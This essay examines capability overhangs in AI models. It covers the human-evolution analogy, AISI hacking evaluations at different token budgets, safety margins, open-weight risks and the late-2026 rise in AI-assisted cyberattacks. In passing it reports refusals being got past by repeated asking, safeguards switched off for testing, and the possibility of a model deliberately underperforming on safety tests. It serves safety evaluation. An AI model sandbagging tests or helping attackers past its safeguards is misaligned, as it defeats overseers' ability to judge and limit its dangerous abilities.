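### Whether anyone knows what culture did

Jan Kulveit thinks Pope has the history wrong. Many animals pass on more than genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers influence their offspring through hormones, and beavers inherit dams. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, and evolution had found so many ways to do it, it is odd that only humans advanced so rapidly.

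Pope answers that these other channels already carry as much as they can. They give each generation a fixed head start, whereas human culture can keep growing. Kulveit doubts that the channels are at their limit, since imitation could probably transmit more than it does in most animals. Perhaps another change came first, such as the arrival of symbolic language, and people then evolved to pass on more because they had more worth passing on.

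Kulveit illustrates the alternative with a fantasy in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits gains a large advantage. Our ancestors could have had the ability to transmit far more than 128 bits for a million years and gained nothing, because nobody had found the right string. Once somebody did, the change would be abrupt. If culture began in this way, a similar accident could happen with AI, and Pope's reassurance does not hold.

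Archaeologists disagree about the cause, so Kulveit is right that it is unsettled. But an event nobody understands is a poor basis for a warning. Kulveit partly accepts this, and is also skeptical of some attempts to draw strong conclusions from human evolution.

### How much one jump should change anyone's mind

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, defends the analogy by arguing that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely think a sudden jump in AI less likely. If so, the jump that did happen must be at least slight evidence for one in AI.

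The reasoning is sound, and one can put it as an equation:

odds after = odds before × *P*(human jump | general tendency) / *P*(human jump | no general tendency)

The "general tendency" is for learning systems to improve in sudden jumps. In a reply to Mowshowitz, Pope describes Soares as treating the human jump as nearly certain if the tendency exists and nearly impossible if it does not, which would make the jump very strong evidence for the tendency. Pope thinks the jump was nearly certain either way, because the waste of learning explains it. That makes the fraction 1, so the jump does not change the odds that the tendency exists.

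A reader who gives Pope's explanation a 50 percent chance of being right, and thinks a jump very unlikely otherwise, should put the bottom of the fraction at about one half, which makes the fraction 2. A prior estimate of 20 percent for a general tendency should then rise to 33 percent. That is a real increase, but people sometimes cite human evolution with far more confidence than 33 percent.

Pope also objects that the same cause can affect two systems differently, and so recommends working out what drives each one. Mowshowitz sees closer parallels, and compares AI systems that do AI research to people who learn how to teach others. Pope's method seems better to me, but it is limited by our understanding of the human case, which Kulveit criticized.

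A commenter on Mowshowitz's post disputes the claim that AI already has an equivalent of culture, arguing that a person can start using a new theorem after hearing it, whereas a language model needs many training examples to use it reliably. Others replied that people need repetition too, and that models can easily use a fact once it is in their context. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, looks for three ingredients: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them without limit. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public AI models did not have all three to any significant degree. This is no longer quite true, because agents on EinsteinArena, the platform where agents raised the bound on the kissing number, propose solutions, keep the better ones and build on them, although only in mathematics.

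Byrnes does not think evolution is a great analogy either. In his alternative, as *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes it, a designer called "Ev" sets up the first humans and then goes away for 100,000 years. The danger in this version comes from how long a learning system runs without supervision. This comparison is more practical because developers can decide how closely to watch a model that runs on their own computers, though not once they publish its weights.

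### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano had offered a different reason for doubting the analogy in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated. Christiano argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. A chimpanzee that passed on knowledge gained little from it, even though the habit would eventually make a whole species powerful. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at culture, but there was little selection pressure for them.

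According to this argument, progress is usually steady in whatever a process selects for and can be abrupt in everything else. Evolution selected for reproduction, which improved steadily, while human technology advanced abruptly as a side effect. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so usefulness should grow steadily.

Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, finds this plausible but far from fully convincing. Ngo gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI, but warns that both questions are hard to pin down. Ngo does not multiply the figures, but if Christiano needs both claims to be true, and they are independent, the chance is only 15 percent. That is probably too harsh, because progress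 could be fairly steady even if developers missed a few simple improvements.

Ngo compares three explanations for why animals lack advanced culture. Culture may be of little use to a species without other human abilities (40 percent), evolution may not have selected for it directly (45 percent), or it may be too complex for animals to acquire (15 percent). Only the second clearly supports Christiano's view. If culture becomes useful only once a species has good enough memory and social skills, it might bring little benefit at first and a great deal later, even under a process that aimed at it from the start.

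People can also overlook useful ideas for a long time. Ngo recalls that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*, and doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. An idea that arrives late may have a larger effect if it works better with more computing power. Step-by-step prompting, for example, helped large models far more than small ones.

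The most useful idea in this debate for understanding latent abilities is the distinction between the abilities a process selects for and those it produces as by-products. GPT-3's skill at step-by-step arithmetic, for example, was a by-product of training it to predict text. Ngo thinks developers might build general AI in a similar way, by training models on the most easily measured tasks that seem to need high intelligence and hoping that the skills carry over to other tasks. If Christiano is right, the abilities that developers train for and measure should improve steadily, and surprises should come from other abilities. A dangerous ability may well be one of these, unless it depends closely on one that developers measure, as hacking depends on programming.

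### Five differences between early humans and trained models

Whatever caused the human jump, AI models differ from early humans in at least five ways that affect the likely size of an overhang and how quickly it could disappear.

| Difference | Size of the overhang | Suddenness |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn from accumulated human culture | Less left to invent, more left to find | More sudden |
| Thousands of people look for hidden abilities | Smaller | Less sudden |
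| Copies are exact | Smaller over time | More sudden |
| Researchers can repeat experiments | Smaller | Less sudden |
| New models replace old ones within months | Larger for each model | Less sudden between releases |

A model is trained on much of what humanity has written, so it does not have to wait for others to invent arithmetic or programming. Prehistoric humans had hidden potential largely because the culture they needed to express it did not yet exist, and this reason mostly does not apply to models. But a model may have learned many skills that no one has tested. Prehistoric people needed generations to invent the bow after circumstances became favorable, while a prompt can bring out a skill already in the weights within seconds.

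Users of a popular model constantly test what it can do, whereas early people were not trying to discover what their own brains could do. Users should therefore find the easy gains soon after release, in many small steps. But their search is uneven. They mostly want help with work and entertainment, and people who look for dangerous abilities may keep quiet about what they find.

Discoveries last longer when they are copied more exactly. Ngo notes that if the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90 to 95 percent, the expected length of a chain of learners doubles. With a chance of *p* at each step, the skill lasts an average of 1/(1 − *p*) generations, including the inventor's, which is 10 generations at 90 percent, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. For a computer file, *p* is practically 1, so a method need never be lost and can reach every user in a day. Exact copying explains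 how quickly methods spread better than it explains how they improve. *Cumulative Culture*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that culture also depends on people preferring to keep improvements, and exact copying preserves bad methods just as well as good ones.

Researchers can also rerun the same model with one thing changed. This reduces the overhang only for abilities that somebody thinks to test, and gives warning only if researchers run the tests before other people find the ability.

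When models are replaced often, users have less time to search each one. In the earlier example, users took 100 days on average to find a powerful prompt. If a new model replaces the old one after 180 days, there is a 17 percent chance that nobody will have found the prompt by then. If finding it takes ten years on average, the chance is 95 percent. Each model may therefore go out of use with abilities that nobody ever saw. Most of these abilities will do no harm once the model is out of use. Users can apply the methods they have found to the next model from its first day, so new releases will bring much of the visible improvement. Models with published weights are an exception, because people can keep searching them indefinitely.

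Together, these differences make it very unlikely that a widely used model would have a delay anywhere near as long as the human one. They also allow a hidden ability, once found, to spread far faster than any prehistoric invention.

### Possibility proof, source of hypotheses or forecast

Prehistory provides a possibility proof, though a more limited one than people usually claim. Farming and writing show that a learner's way of life can change radically while its inherited brain stays much the same. Behavioral modernity may show this too, but only if the demographic account or something like it is correct. For AI, the proof adds little to what experiments have established directly. Researchers have already raised fixed models' scores several times over by adding a few words to the prompt.

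The human case is more valuable as a source of hypotheses. Henrich's model raises the question of whether a group of agents needs a minimum size or amount of contact to keep a difficult skill, which experiments on single models would be unlikely to raise. Christiano's argument suggests that sudden gains will be more common in abilities that developers do not train for or measure. Pope's account implies that preserving what models work out in use should matter more than adding copies that forget it. Researchers can test all three hypotheses on AI systems, and the results will not depend on whether the story about early humans is true.

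The analogy does not provide a forecast. There is only one human history, and only a species that had been through such a jump could discuss it, so we would see one in our past even if jumps were extremely rare. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) similarly argues that research on systems that keep producing novelty has trouble telling general features from accidents when it relies on a single example. The analogy also has no timescale. The length of the human delay depends on the definitions used, and the archaeological record does not show how many days of a model's use it should correspond to.

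## How much ability remains unexpressed and what safety tests can rule out

We cannot estimate the size of today's capability overhang from the human delay. People have argued about that size mostly from their own experience with models, but in 2026 public evaluators began to measure parts of the overhang.

### The dispute over today's overhang

Clark concluded from the ARTEMIS results in December 2025 that AI systems are more powerful than they appear, and he sees the same pattern in science and mathematics. He thinks a scaffold does for a model roughly what a management structure does for employees, so people who manage others well should also be good at getting more out of models. If he is right, organizational skill alone could produce large gains from models already on sale.

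Some participants in forum debates that year went further, arguing that developers leave many abilities undiscovered because they move on to the next model before properly studying the last one. They added that people use models much better than they did three years earlier, and will probably improve as much again in the next three. They did not think it mattered that nobody can name the future methods now, because nobody could have named the past ones in advance either.

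Skeptics asked for an example of a useful task that current models fail at but could do with a general scaffold. They doubted that a scaffold would help much, because they had seen models fail in ways that looked like a lack of intelligence, such as being unable to fix hard bugs in unfamiliar code. They also pointed out that many successful prompts work for only one task and depend on the writer's knowledge of it. Finally, they thought reinforcement learning had already brought out much of the ability that was easy to reach.

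One skeptic suggested a good test of how large the overhang is, which is to see whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people used them as well as possible. The old models should come close if the overhang is large and stay well behind if it is small. Another skeptic guessed that spending vast sums on running a model might produce its successors' abilities 6 to 12 months early, but thought this would be too expensive to be practical.

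The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has since measured how larger token budgets affect performance on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had an 80 percent time horizon of about 2 hours when each attempt could use 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when it could use 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon doubles every 4.7 months as new models come out. At that rate, a sevenfold rise equals about 13 months of progress. The trend AISI found with the larger budget was about 60 percent steeper, so on that trend the same rise equals fewer months.

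In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with the larger budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Clark quotes a rate of $60 an hour for professional security testers, so 14 hours of their work would cost $840. For hacking, then, the skeptic made a reasonable guess about the size of the gain but overestimated its cost.

Extra budget helps much less with some other tasks. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. It suggests that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher spending raised scores on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, but did not meaningfully improve them on a test of defending against attacks. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across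 Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget hardly helped one model even on Cybench. Older models may be worse at using extra tokens, since AISI found smaller gains in models released before November 2025.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also offers some evidence on whether older models can catch up. It describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A better scaffold might have let Sol succeed occasionally, but raising its success rate from zero to 100% would take an unusually large improvement.

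The overhang in hacking therefore looks large when measured from a test that allows few tokens, but it is probably smaller than the gain from some new models. Part of it is already visible to users, because a coding agent left running for hours may use more tokens than a typical test. The skeptics' case is stronger for tasks where the model gets little feedback. But developers have also put less effort into many of these tasks than into programming, so nobody has tried very hard to find out how well models can do them.

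### What a failed test rules out

A model that breaks into a test network can do at least that much, but a failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with the methods and amount of computing used in the test. A safety test can therefore set an upper limit on a model's ability only for the methods it includes, and only if more computing would not have helped.

The token budget can greatly affect a test's result. AISI's The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have correctly reported that every model failed, but readers could easily have taken this as proof that no model could do it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on this network and a simulated industrial system,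 and found no budget at which performance leveled off.

The number of attempts also limits what a test can rule out. If a model fails all 10 runs of a simulated attack, the tester can rule out only success rates above 26 percent by the usual statistical standard, because a model with that rate would fail 10 times in a row about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 10 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. After 100 failures, the tester can rule out rates above 3 percent, but an attacker who also made 100 attempts could still have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. To be reassuring, a test needs many more attempts than an attacker is likely to make.

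It also matters whose behavior the tester is trying to bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes "human-bounding" from "generalization-bounding" elicitation. In human-bounding elicitation, testers act as malicious users and try to get dangerous results from the model with prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning. The result is a fair upper limit on what those users could get from it if the testers are more capable than the people they stand in for. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model.

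Generalization-bounding elicitation concerns what a model might do after release if something in its context triggers dangerous behavior that never appeared in testing, even if no user intends harm. Testers need a stand-in that behaves at least as dangerously as the released model could. They may use a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to attempt whatever people ask, including dangerous tasks. This training should remove a general reluctance to do harm, but it might not affect a model that deliberately does badly on a few important tests.

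A team of expert hackers could therefore estimate a good upper limit on what criminals can get a model to do, but learn little about what it might do in a company's ordinary work. The gains from prompts, scaffolds and teamwork are mainly evidence of what people can get a model to do.

Even a good estimate of the most that users can get a model to do will go out of date, because researchers will keep publishing better methods. Redwood Research doubts that any developer can match the whole research community. But a lone attacker has to rely largely on published methods, which testers can also read about. Testers can stay ahead of such an attacker if they repeat their tests whenever methods improve.

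### Larger budgets and tests without safeguards

AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which extra computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. In its tests with the security company Irregular, about 8 percent of AISI's tasks required a budget of more than 10 million tokens. At an average of $10 per attempt, 10 attempts at all 96 of AISI's tasks would cost about $9,600, which a large developer could easily afford. Long simulated attacks cost more, as does the staff time to build them.

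The need for large budgets may be growing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models more tokens, a way to shorten their context, and repeated chances to submit an answer. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test that keeps the same small budget can understate each generation's ability by more than the last. The paper recommends reporting scores across a range of budgets instead of as a single number.

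*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that small changes to the prompt, scaffold or token budget can reverse a reported result. The final score does not show why a model failed, but testers who read the record of each run can often see whether it ran out of tokens, refused the task or could not work out how to continue. The failure reveals much about the model's ability only in the last case.

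Before testing the Astra models on Zero Energy, AISI switched off their cyber safeguards so that refusals would not hide an ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. But nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do under those conditions, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary user could do to a real company.

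OpenAI says the public version of Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 10 attempts would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. In practice attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. But repeated attempts can succeed even when the refusal rate is high, so testers should measure ability without counting on refusals.

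Undiscovered hacking skills matter less in a model as capable as Astra than in a weaker one, because Astra's known skills are already dangerous. Its safety therefore depends on safeguards and on who has access, and no test of ability can rule out the danger. Testers also run out of hard tasks. By May 2026, AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest narrow tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so it could not use those tasks to measure how much more the models could do with more tokens.

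### A margin for later gains

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer" to account for improvements after release. A developer would introduce protective measures when a model's abilities reach a level somewhat below what is considered dangerous.

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs strong protections if users could get it to complete 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The developer will test the model again in six months and must estimate how far its score could rise before then. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises success rates by about the same amount, assumed here to be 5 percentage points. All the numbers in this example are invented.

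| Source of gain within six months | Assumption | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets | Some users spend four times as much as the testers (two doublings) | 10 |
| Cheaper tokens | Prices halve, so the same money buys one more doubling | 5 |
| Better prompts and scaffolds | As much as the largest gain with earlier models | 10 |
| Total margin | | 25 |

The developer would therefore apply the protections to any model that scores at least 25 percent. A new model that scores 30 percent would get them, although it is 20 points below the danger level.

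If the developer planned to retest after three months, the gains from cheaper tokens and better scaffolds might be only half as large. The margin would shrink to 17.5 points, and protections would start at 32.5 percent. The same model could then go without them until the next test. More frequent testing can replace part of the margin, but only if the developer can still restrict the model after a bad retest result.

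The weakest number in the table is the 10 points for better prompts and scaffolds, because it rests on the assumption that the next discovery will be no larger than earlier ones. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the largest PaLM model's score on school math by 39 points, more than the whole margin. But adding the gains together may overstate the total, since enhancements often overlap. A margin is a reasonable precaution against ordinary progress, but it cannot guarantee safety against a method nobody has thought of.

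### Models with published weights

Publishing a model's weights lets users keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it not to change. It also lets safety researchers study the model more closely. But the developer can no longer watch for misuse or improve the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies if retesting later produces a warning.

The margin in the worked example would have to cover years instead of months. At the same rates, two years of falling prices would add 20 points, and two years of better prompts and scaffolds would add 40. With another 10 points for users who outspend the testers, the margin would be 70 points, so even a model that scored zero would need protections. The gains would probably slow before then, but the developer cannot know this at release.

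The protections on open-weight models are also weaker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The testers did not need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because it refused tasks only occasionally and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

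AISI found that the best open models matched the hacking ability that leading closed models had four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. The open models were also cheaper. A long attack attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, someone could make about 71 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek didn't get as far in the attack.

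AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It is guessing that the underestimate is small, since measuring it would require that effort. People who download the models have years to try, and fine-tuning is cheap.

Testers may have little time to assess a model before its weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the model well below the leading ones. According to TechInformed, the agencies gave it 41 tasks based on weaknesses in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the most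 capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. The agencies used only some of their tests because of how they had to host the model.

Moonshot has since published the weights. The score of zero was useful evidence that an ordinary attacker could not immediately use Kimi K3 for this kind of attack, but it does not rule out that someone will later make such an attack work by fine-tuning the model or building a scaffold.

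The danger from any one open model may still be limited. An attacker in 2028 will have little reason to spend months improving a model from 2026 if newer open models can do more. Companies can also use the months before open models catch up to repair their systems. An old model's hidden abilities matter most if developers stop publishing stronger models or become much better at protecting new ones against misuse.

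### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) advises on defending against "agentic offensive frameworks", which are scaffolds that guide a model through an attack. Developers originally made these frameworks for organizations to test their own defenses. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers pair the frameworks with cheap open models, or buy access to other models from illegal resellers.

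*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found attackers exploiting known weaknesses with tools they could already have obtained. The AI frameworks helped because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. An exposed password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that the open models in use were older ones with easily overcome safeguards, and that a sophisticated scaffold can turn them into powerful hacking tools. This resembles a capability overhang. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker only named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited a flaw in how the organization's systems handled database requests.

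Loui's examples suggest that better tools matter, but the NCSC's report cannot show how much of the rise the tools caused. Open models were improving at the same time. GLM-5.2 appeared in June, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights in late July, shortly before the rise began. Some attackers also used resold access to other models, which may have been newer and stronger. Lower prices could have increased the number of attacks even if neither the tools nor the models had improved. Because the frameworks are easy to detect, the attacks organizations report may not be typical of all attacks.

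A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) emphasized the "unrelenting progress of frontier AI models". That phrase reasonably describes the growing risk, especially after the Zero Energy results, but it does not establish what caused the autumn attacks.

As with the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a successful attack does not show whether the success came from the model or the scaffold. If investigators recorded the model and scaffold used in each incident, testers could try older models in the newer scaffolds on a simulated network.
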